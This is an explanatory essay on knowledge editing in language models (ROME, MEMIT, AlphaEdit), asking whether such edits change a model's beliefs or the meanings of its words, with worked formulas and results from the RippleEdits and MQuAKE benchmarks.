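# Whether knowledge editing in language models changes beliefs or word meanings

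## What is a knowledge edit, and how could it change a meaning?

A knowledge edit is a deliberate change that makes a language model give a new answer about one chosen fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for making these edits. The paper's web page shows the stock example, an edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. When prompted about travelling to the Tower from Berlin, the edited model writes as if the Tower were in Rome, and when prompted about nearby sights, it suggests places in Rome. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still uses the example, tracing the same edit through the inside of a model.

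Suppose someone asks the edited model which country the Eiffel Tower is in, and it answers "France". This pair of answers is hypothetical, but experimenters have found many mismatches like it. Perhaps the model has changed its belief about where the Tower is but has not inferred the country from it. Perhaps the words "Eiffel Tower" no longer mean for the model what they mean for everyone else. Or perhaps the edit has left it with no definite view about the Tower. Which of these is true matters to anyone who edits models to correct them, because changing what a word means does not fix a mistake about the world.

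### Models, weights and facts

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. It writes by choosing one of these pieces, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The computation depends on numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a huge body of existing text. GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Meng and colleagues edited, has 1.5 billion weights. An observer can see that the model gives "Paris" a high probability after the words "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", but no single weight contains the sentence "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

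Researchers who edit models write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. Meng and colleagues give the example (Megan Rapinoe, plays sport professionally, soccer). For the Eiffel Tower, the triple is (Eiffel Tower, located in the city of, Paris), and the edit changes only the object, from Paris to Rome. To test whether the model has the fact, the researcher turns s and r into a prompt and checks whether the model continues with o.

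*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit as changing the model's output for one prompt from an undesired object to a desired one. The editor usually does this by computing a small change to the weights (a weight edit), but can instead state the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights alone (an in-context edit). Intended uses include keeping models up to date, removing sensitive information and correcting mistakes, all without retraining the model from scratch.

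A triple also leaves out context. Hase and colleagues point out that a typical request consists of a pair such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A person who heard that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would want to know whether somebody had moved it, whether it had always been there, or whether the speaker meant a replica, because each would have different consequences for what else to believe.

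### How researchers score an edit

Three measures of an edit have become standard, though their names vary slightly. Efficacy, or reliability, is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt the edit targeted. Generalisation is whether it also gives the new answer when the question is reworded. Specificity, or locality, is whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

The exact definitions are weaker than these descriptions suggest. Meng and colleagues built a data set called CounterFact, with 21,919 records, each containing a false statement for an editor to install. An edit counts as effective there if the model afterwards gives the new object a higher probability than the old one:

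P[o\*] > P[o^c]

where o\* is the new object (Rome) and o^c the original, correct one (Paris). Rome only has to beat Paris; it need not be the model's favourite continuation. The paraphrase score makes the same comparison on reworded prompts. For specificity, the test takes neighbouring subjects for which the old object is true, say the Louvre, and checks that Paris still beats Rome for them. Meng and colleagues chose neighbours because an earlier test that used randomly chosen facts hardly registered any damage, since an edit is most likely to spill over onto similar subjects.

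An editing method can easily do well on one measure at the expense of another. When Meng and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL further on each new statement, the new answer was more probable than the old one every time on the target prompt and 87.9% of the time on paraphrases. But neighbours kept their correct answer in only 40.4% of cases, against 78.1% in the unedited model. This is roughly like moving the Louvre to Rome along with the Eiffel Tower. Their own method, ROME, which rewrites part of one layer of the model, scored 100% on the target prompt, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbours.

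Text written by edited models shows the same trade-offs. Meng and colleagues edited a model to say, falsely, that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After an edit by one rival to ROME, the model described Curie as a doctor or as a physicist depending on the wording of the prompt. Edits by two other methods also made the model describe Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist, as a medical scientist. ROME did not change how the model described Millikan, but the edited model wrote that Curie invented the first vaccine.

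Meng and colleagues drew a fairly strong conclusion from results like these. They write that "knowing differs from saying", and they take generalisation and specificity to be the two hallmarks that separate a change in what a model knows from a new phrase it can parrot. Good scores on both do rule out the crudest kind of parroting, but they don't show whether the model still places the tower in France. "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" is neither a paraphrase of the question about the city nor unrelated to it, so a model that answers "Rome" for the city and "France" for the country can get full marks on all three measures.

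*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists reliability, paraphrase and locality as what the field has traditionally evaluated. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a broader definition of generality, which includes every question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact. By that standard, the model that says "France" has failed. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also reports that many methods score almost perfectly on the conventional measures even though the edited models remain prone to producing the original answer.

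### Why "belief"?

Researchers often speak of editing knowledge. *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023) instead refers to updating beliefs, and explains in a footnote that "belief" is the weaker term. On a traditional account, knowledge is belief that is both true and justified, so it takes more to show that a model knows something than that it believes it. For example, someone could believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but couldn't know it, because it is false.

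In an earlier version of the same paper, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) explain more fully why they use the word "belief". They want to study the beliefs *of* models rather than the knowledge *in* them, since a model can hold a great deal of knowledge for its human readers, as a library does. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we could give a raccoon's inner state some technical name instead of "belief", but we would still use the ordinary logic of belief to predict what the raccoon will do. They also adopt criteria from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, according to which beliefs should, to varying degrees, combine with one another and with motives, respond to new information and show some logical consistency. The published version uses "factual belief" more cautiously, to mean only information that a model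 stores and that a prompt or further training can bring out.

This choice of word led Hase and colleagues to add two measures to the usual ones. If consistency is part of having beliefs, a test of belief updating has to check the consequences of an update. In their example, the statement being updated is that a viper is a vertebrate. The update should carry over to "A viper has a brain", which follows from it, but should not affect "A viper is venomous", which is about the same animal but does not follow.

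The models, which were small (around 100 million weights), were not very consistent even before any edit. They gave matching answers to paraphrases 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and only 25.8% on another. When a model was right about a statement like the one on vertebrates, it was usually right about what followed from it (85.6%). A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models made this kind of reverse inference in only 16.5% of cases. To tell whether an edit caused a missing inference, one therefore has to know whether the model made that inference before the edit.

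Newer models seem to do better in this respect. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 differently framed questions to a range of models about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which was whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They then tested whether they could predict the answers from a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, they largely could. Given two cases, the prediction put them in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of such models, but leave open whether there is more to belief than usefulness for prediction. They did not edit any models, however, and a model may well have beliefs about kidney disease without acquiring one about the Tower when an editor changes some of its weights.

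The word also brings a theory with it. Philosophers and logicians have studied for decades how a rational agent should revise its beliefs when new information contradicts old, and Hase and colleagues call model editing "essentially belief revision" in their 2024 critique. In the classical version of that theory, an agent that accepts a new claim gives up whichever old beliefs do the least explanatory work, until the remainder is consistent. For the Tower there is a choice to make. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" contradict each other only together with "Rome is in Italy", and one could in principle keep the first two by relocating Rome. A sensible reviser would drop France, since moving Rome would upset far more of what it believes. (A tester who hears "France" should therefore also ask which country Rome is in.)

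The same critique lists reasons to doubt that the theory applies. A model might reproduce the beliefs of many different writers depending on context, or it might be more like a database that people curate. It is also unclear why a little extra training on one sentence should trigger any process the model may have learned for taking in new information.

### Meaning as a role in inference

The discussion so far has treated word meanings as fixed and considered only what the model holds true. Conceptual role semantics, a family of theories about meaning, makes that assumption questionable. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, defines it as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in an agent's mental life, in perception, thought and decision-making. This definition covers symbols in computers as well as brains, and includes how they would be used in other circumstances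 as well as how they are actually used.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* illustrates the idea with the word "brother". On this view, someone who understands the word is ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". One argument for the view is that responding correctly to things is not enough for understanding. A device could say "red" whenever something red appeared and still lack the concept, if it could not infer that red things are coloured and not blue. An edited model that produces "Rome" on cue might lack understanding in the same way.

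A person can start saying a new sentence because they have changed their mind or because they have changed what they mean by a word. Anna thinks her neighbour Tom is married. When she learns that he isn't, she starts saying "Tom is a bachelor". She also stops expecting to meet his wife, and would take the sentence back if she saw a wedding photograph. Ben starts saying "Tom is a bachelor" too, but he readily agrees that Tom has a wife, and he calls every married man who lives alone a bachelor. Ben has learned nothing new about Tom's marriage. He has started using "bachelor" to mean something else, so anyone who took his sentence at face value would misunderstand what he thinks. We can tell the two changes apart by which other sentences Anna and Ben accept.

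Ordinary speakers who accept that something is in Rome are ready to conclude that it is in Italy. The edited model produces the sentence "The Tower is in Rome" but does not infer that the Tower is in Italy. If inferences like this one fix what the words mean, the model's sentence may not mean what the editor wanted it to mean.

The scope of the argument depends on which inferences help determine a word's meaning. If all of them do, every change of belief changes some meaning, and even Anna means something new by "Tom". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious problem for the theory, because nobody's words would keep their meaning for long. Murzi and Steinberger (2015), in *Inferentialism*, note that many versions of the theory therefore let only some inferences determine meaning. We can call these inferences meaning-constitutive, since a speaker must be disposed to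 draw them in order to mean that thing by the word. "Bachelor, therefore unmarried" is a natural candidate. "Eiffel Tower, therefore in France" is a much weaker one, because a child who puts the Tower in London seems to be wrong about the Tower, not talking about something else. "In Rome, therefore in Italy" is between the two.

### Three descriptions of the edited model

The model that answers "Rome" and "France" could therefore have a revised belief, a changed concept, or an incoherent state. One odd answer is not enough to tell which, but we would expect the model's other outputs to differ depending on which it is.

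If the edit revised a belief, the model should mostly treat the Tower as a building in Rome. It should name Italy as the country, suggest flying to Rome to visit it, and leave it out of a list of sights in Paris. Naming France as the country would be a slip like those people make when they haven't thought something through. Such slips should be the exception, and reminding the model that Rome is in Italy should usually be enough to make it correct itself.

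If an edit changed a concept, the model's answers would form a different, stable pattern. The model would keep saying "France" however the question was worded, and a reminder about Italy would have no effect, because the answers would not conflict given how the model uses the words. An interpreter should be able to find a new reading on which the answers make sense together. Perhaps "is in Rome", said of the Tower, now expresses some looser tie to the city. The model should also still be able to give the old facts when the question uses other words. If asked about the tower at the entrance to the 1889 World's Fair, without the name, it would still answer "Paris".

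If the model's state is incoherent, no such reading exists. Its answers would change with the phrasing of the prompt in ways that have nothing to do with the Tower, and if someone pointed out the contradiction, it might answer "Italy" one time and "Paris" the next. We could describe which prompts produce which words, but there would be no fact about where the model takes the Tower to be.

Some early tests show that these expectations are hard to apply. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes trials of ROME, mostly on GPT-2. When the prompt included the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model wrote as if the Tower were in Rome. When the prompt was about Rome and didn't name the Tower, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and when the prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the Tower in Paris. Meng and colleagues had warned that their edits work in only one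 direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

These answers depend on the prompt in an orderly way, though they look incoherent at first. The name brings out the new answer, as one would expect if only the name had changed its role. A defender of the belief description could reply that the model has the new belief but fails to retrieve it without the right cue, as people sometimes do. The post raises the question of whether such edits affect a concept or only a string of letters, and its trials with another word did not settle it. After an edit to where "cheese" comes from, the answer for the French word "fromage" stayed the same, while the answers for some particular cheeses changed.

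## What do ROME and MEMIT change inside the model?

ROME and MEMIT use a formula to calculate a change to the model's weights instead of training the model on the new fact. ROME changes one matrix (a table of weights) in one layer, and MEMIT changes one matrix in each of several neighbouring layers. The possible effects of an edit depend on what the edited matrix normally does.

ROME and MEMIT edit transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers (a vector) for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds two things to a token's vector. Its attention part adds information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part adds the result of a calculation on that token's vector alone. A vector never receives information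 from later tokens, so in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the vector at "Tower" contains nothing from "is located in the city of". The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, "of", so information retrieved at "Tower" can affect the prediction only if attention carries it to "of".

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the experimenter records every vector. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third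 run has the same noise, but the experimenter restores one recorded vector, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried something the answer depends on.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token seemed to come from the feed-forward layers. Restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

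To test the role of the feed-forward parts, Meng and colleagues restored clean vectors as before, but held the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token to their noisy values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring them in higher layers still worked. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference. These results fit the account Meng and colleagues proposed, in which the feed-forward parts in the middle layers turn a representation of the name into facts about the thing named, and attention then copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact.

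### The key and the value

A feed-forward part multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of facts. The vector that goes into W is a key k, the vector that comes out is a value v, and looking up a fact is the multiplication Wk = v. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention.) ROME changes W so that it returns a new value for one key, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

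The key for the edit, k\*, represents the subject. To find it, the editor puts 50 short random texts in front of "The Eiffel Tower", runs the model on each, records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name, and averages the results. This calculation doesn't use the relation, so ROME has no separate keys for the Tower's location, height and architect. W therefore outputs the new value whenever the model processes the name, whichever question follows.

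The new value, v\*, has to make the model say "Rome". To find it, the editor substitutes a trial vector for the feed-forward output at the end of the name. It then adjusts the vector step by step, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model gives "Rome" a high probability after the location prompt. To control what Meng and colleagues call "essence drift", the search also penalises any vector that changes how the model continues the words "The Eiffel Tower is a".

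This penalty is meant to keep the concept fixed while one fact changes. It treats what kind of thing the Tower is as essential and its location as open to revision. In the terms of conceptual role semantics, it gives some protection to the inference from "Eiffel Tower" to "tower", which might be part of the name's meaning, and none to the inference to "France". But the penalty uses only one sentence opening, and the search can accept some drift to make "Rome" more probable. An edit could therefore keep the penalty low and still change much of what the model infers from the name.

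### The update, with a toy case

With k\* and v\* in hand, ROME replaces W with

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here W is the old matrix and W' the new one. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that a row times a column gives a single number. C is a matrix that records which directions the model's keys commonly take. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are a large collection of keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse. Λ is the gap between the value we want, v\*, and the value W gives for k\*, divided by a number that makes W' times k\* exactly equal v\*. Of all the matrices that map k\* to v\*, W' has the smallest total squared error on the other stored pairs.

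A two-dimensional example shows how the edit affects other keys. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The edited key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1). The key (0, 1), at right angles to it, still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to give (0.6, 0.8), now gives (0, 1.4). It points partly in the direction of the edited key, so its output changes by 0.6Λ.

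For any key k, the update adds the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. Only the multiplier varies from key to key, and it depends on the keys' geometry. If the key for the Louvre resembles the key for the Eiffel Tower, part of the edit also applies to the Louvre, even though moving the Tower implies nothing about the Louvre.

The purpose of C is to steer the change away from keys that the model uses often. Suppose C comes from eleven keys: one at (1, 0), one at (0, 1) and nine at (0.6, 0.8). The same edit now has quite different side effects:

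| Key | Output before the edit | After the edit, C = identity | After the edit, C from the eleven keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

The edit now barely changes the output for the common key, but it substantially changes the output for the rare key (0, 1), which the first edit didn't affect. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which usually makes such side effects easier to avoid. Still, ROME weights side effects by how often similar keys appear in a sample of text, regardless of whether the facts associated with those keys should change.

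An edit can also fail to affect inputs it should change. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, suggest that rewording a question can shift the key at the subject's name, so that the edited matrix no longer returns the intended value. The same would apply to other names for the subject. If "La dame de fer", a French nickname for the Tower, produces a key unlike k\*, the model will still place it in Paris. Several layers contribute to the key, so two names for the same thing could have similar keys, but the method doesn't ensure this.

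### Many edits and protected facts

ROME makes one edit at a time, and repeated edits interfere with one another. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that ROME worked well on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, for up to 10 edits and began to fail at 32. After 10,000 edits from CounterFact, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one only 50.2% of the time, which is about chance.

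MEMIT computes a whole batch of edits together. For one layer the change is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys for all the new facts, and R contains the differences between the values the editor wants and the values the old matrix gives. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't require the edited matrix to produce the new values exactly. In the first toy case, with C₀ as the identity, the edited key would give (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new.

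MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds the hidden state that would produce the new answer if placed at the last token of the subject's name in layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step, because changing one layer alters the next layer's input. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on 98.9% of the target prompts and 88.6% of the paraphrases. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing.

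Meng and colleagues set one consistency condition, that a batch of edits may not assign two different objects to the same subject and relation. A batch therefore can't place the Eiffel Tower in both the city of Rome and the city of London. But it could place the tower in the city of Rome and the country of Spain, because "located in the city of" and "located in the country of" are different relations.

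The third method, AlphaEdit, aims to protect other facts more strictly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from the keys of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and look for directions that these keys hardly use. Together these directions form what mathematicians call the null space of the keys. In practice the editor decomposes the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, where K₀ holds the sampled keys, into separate directions, each with a number for how heavily the keys use it. The editor discards every direction whose number exceeds 0.01 and builds from the others a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector lying along them. An update of the form ΔP then has no effect on the protected keys:

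(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

The values for the sampled facts stay the same however large the edit is, though they may shift slightly because the discarding has a threshold. AlphaEdit therefore drops the old facts from the calculation and fits the new ones, while penalising large changes and changes to earlier edits.

In the toy case, protecting (0.6, 0.8) means the edit may use only the direction at right angles to it. Without the penalties, the edited key still gives (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) now keeps its old value exactly. The unprotected key (0, 1) moves even further than in the table, to (0.75, 0.25). If (0, 1) were protected as well, no direction would remain and the edit would be impossible. A milder version happens in real models. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the projection weakens an edit whose key lies partly along crowded directions.

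Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, a model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of target prompts and MEMIT on 65.7%. There was little room for improvement on GPT-J, where MEMIT already reached 98.6%. However, LLaMA3's score for neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% under AlphaEdit, so the guarantee about the sampled keys evidently doesn't cover everything that an editor would like to leave unchanged.

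Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success rates as the original paper and found that performance held for up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. The benefit was uneven across newer models. They note that the editor computes the protected directions once, from a fixed sample, and that the proof assumes the editor has found the right key. These findings don't count against using AlphaEdit for moderate numbers of edits. But if the sample includes "The Tower is in France", the projection protects that fact as firmly as it protects the boiling point of water.

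### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, and found that on average it generalised best at the last token of the subject, in about the same middle layers that causal tracing had picked out. This looked like confirmation that the facts are stored there.

Hase and colleagues checked whether this also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing found that particular fact, as they should have if its location mattered. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

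ROME also worked at almost every layer. It achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, though tracing placed many of the facts outside the usual editing range. To bring the task closer to tracing, Hase and colleagues then tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing helped most in the last task, which copies the tracing set-up, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

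They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in other layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still credit causal tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, which is a good place to edit. But they argue that tracing identifies where information about the fact passes through the model, while an editor needs to know where a change will alter the answer.

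Part of the wider dispute over whether models store facts in particular places comes from conflating separate questions. Researchers may be able to read a fact from a component, change the model's answer by disturbing that component, or install a new answer by rewriting its weights. Success at one of these doesn't imply success at another. A successful edit at layer 6 shows that changing that layer can control the answer, but not that the old fact was stored there or that the edit replaced it.

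### Is the old answer gone?

If ROME overwrote the old fact, the original answer should not be recoverable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by searching for a small set of positions in the edited matrix where setting the weights to zero would bring the original answer back. They required the same set of positions, called a "mask", to work for thousands of different edits. A mask trained on one group of facts could then be tested on edits to facts outside that group.

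For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the matrix made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of unseen edits, up from 0.2% before masking. Across the two methods and three models tested, the masks reversed between 68% and 82% of unseen edits. In most cases, the model's top prediction also matched the one it had made before the edit. A mask could hardly have encoded which city or language belonged to each new subject, so that information must have survived elsewhere in the model. The mask might still have encoded something about typical answers, because the training and test facts came from the same ten relations.

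Holmov and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 XL, the edited layer sends out a signal about 35 times as strong as usual, and attention in later layers gives it far more weight than it normally gives to information about a subject. The later feed-forward parts behaved much as before. On average, the edited model gave the new answer a probability of 0.87, whereas the original model had given the correct answer only 0.045. (If we read these numbers as degrees of belief, the edit made the model much surer of the falsehood than it had been of the truth.) The mask removed the surge in attention, and when the researchers kept it in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. The surge in attention can't fully explain how the edits work, since more than a third still succeeded with the mask in place.

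Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*. They recovered the old answers for about 80% of held-out edited facts by changing only the model's input, not the edited weights. This worked across five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, so the result isn't limited to the methods that Holmov and colleagues tested.

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) measured how much each part of a model contributes to the old and new answers before and after an edit. Attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer. They found that both attention and the feed-forward parts suppressed the old answer, whereas Holmov and colleagues found the feed-forward parts largely unaffected. The two groups measured different things, and their disagreement remains unresolved.

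Cao and colleagues found similar patterns for ROME, MEMIT, ordinary further training and in-context edits. An in-context edit changes no weights, so it can't have erased anything, but it promotes the new answer and suppresses the old one in much the same way. So suppression alone can't distinguish a crude intervention in the weights from a model's normal response to being told something new.

### What the mechanism leaves open

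An edited model may have changed its belief even if it still contains the old answer. Someone who learned that engineers had moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome would still remember that it once stood in Paris. Their current belief depends on whether "Paris" still guides their answers about where the Tower is now. Holmov and colleagues come close to treating the stored answer as proof of an unchanged belief when they say that the methods do not modify what the model knows and only block its retrieval. The recovery experiments show that suitable interventions can make "Paris" guide an edited model's answers again, which is some evidence that the change is shallow. They don't show what the model infers without intervention.

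The way ROME computes an edit gives another reason to doubt that it changes beliefs. The editor supplies a subject, a prompt and a new object, and the search for v\* checks the probability of "Rome" and the continuation of "The Eiffel Tower is a". Belief revision requires working out what else would be true if the Tower were in Rome, and ROME has no step for this.

Still, ordinary training contains no such step either. It adjusts weights to predict the next token, and whatever ability a model has to draw consequences develops as a by-product. An edit could benefit from that ability. Suppose that the later layers produce "Italy" from some of the same vector features they use to produce "Rome". A value chosen only to produce "Rome" might then also produce "Italy", if the edited layer comes early enough for later ones to use the result. Whether this happens depends on how the particular model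 works, and the formula neither ensures it nor rules it out.

ROME attaches the new value to a key computed from the subject's name, and that value then feeds into every use of the name that produces a similar key. This also gives some support to the concept reading, because the edit seems to change what the name calls up. But it doesn't decide between the two readings, because a fact about the Tower has to connect with the model's representation of the Tower somehow, and a real change of belief about its location might well alter the same vector.

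The mechanism could also produce an incoherent state. The old answer remains available in parts of the model, the new one arrives as an unusually strong signal, and attention determines how much each contributes. A prompt that shifts the balance can bring the old answer back. That would be harmless if the prompt asked about the Tower's past, but not if it differed only in irrelevant wording from a prompt that produces the new answer.

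## Which consequences of an edited fact does the model accept?

If an edit changes where a model believes the Eiffel Tower is, its answers to other questions that depend on the Tower's location should change too. In 2023, researchers began to measure this systematically with two benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) called RippleEdits and MQuAKE. Models with edited weights did poorly on both, even when they reliably repeated the edited fact. Models usually did much better when the new fact was stated in the prompt instead.

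### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that an edit implies its "ripple effects". They built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. They give its size as 5,000 edits, though the three groups they describe add up to 4,000. The largest group has 2,000 facts that Wikidata's editors added or changed after July 2022, so older models wouldn't know them. Another 1,000 edits are about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 are about popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. The edits in these two groups are false, because a program replaced the true object with another of the same type. For example, one edit names Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina as Bill Gates's wife.

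Cohen and colleagues wrote sentence templates by hand for each of 54 relations, along with rules for what else changes when that relation changes. A program used these to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit, under six criteria. They illustrate the criteria with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince. The table gives scores on edits to popular subjects for a small model whose weights were edited and a much larger model that had the new fact in its prompt.

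| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | MEMIT on GPT-2 XL | GPT-3, fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas | 6.7% | 31.0% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas | 21.2% | 65.6% |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Nicholas as a sibling | 100% | 100% |
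| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 24.3% | 83.8% |

The two compositionality criteria differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the first, the model goes from Prince to his new sibling and then to the sibling's profession. In the second, it has to identify the founder of Paisley Park Records as Prince before it can use the edit.

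Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a more local change. They edited models ranging from GPT-2 XL to GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, though they didn't run every method on every model. They counted only successful edits, and only questions about facts the model could state before the edit. If an edited model didn't give Nicholas's profession, for example, it had been able to do so before.

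The weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the criteria. Aliases were easy, with no score below 86.8%. Logical consequences were much harder, especially for popular subjects. GPT-J edited with ROME got 53.8% of them right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to a popular subject affects more facts.

The simplest method, an in-context edit, did best overall. It states the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. For popular subjects, it scored 57.2% on logical consequences, compared with 22.0% for ROME. On other facts about the subject that should have stayed the same, it scored 78.0%, compared with 20.6% for ROME. The model had known these facts before the edit, so ROME disrupted about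 four in five of them.

LLaMA could draw many of the inferences when the prompt stated the new fact, so a lack of reasoning ability can't explain all the failures after ROME edits. But a model that reasons well from an "Imagine that" prompt hasn't necessarily changed its beliefs, just as a person can answer a question about a hypothetical case without believing it. Unlike this baseline, a weight edit has to make the claim available when the prompt doesn't state it.

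Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers for each of six combinations of model and method. With ROME, the models gave the original answer in 20.5% to 27% of these cases and wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery" in 31% to 45%. The rest (34.5% to 42%) were other wrong answers or unrelated text. This counts somewhat against the idea that the edit gave the name a new but stable meaning, since we would then expect the original answer much more often. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because some of the test questions were about facts that should have stayed the same, and for those the original answer was correct and so would not appear among the failures.

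### MQuAKE and chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on multi-hop questions, which require chaining two, three or four facts. For instance, if an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too.

Some chains contain several edits. In one, the first edit changes the creator of the film character WALL-E to James Watt, and the second moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. To answer "Beijing", the model must combine both edits with an unedited fact, that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

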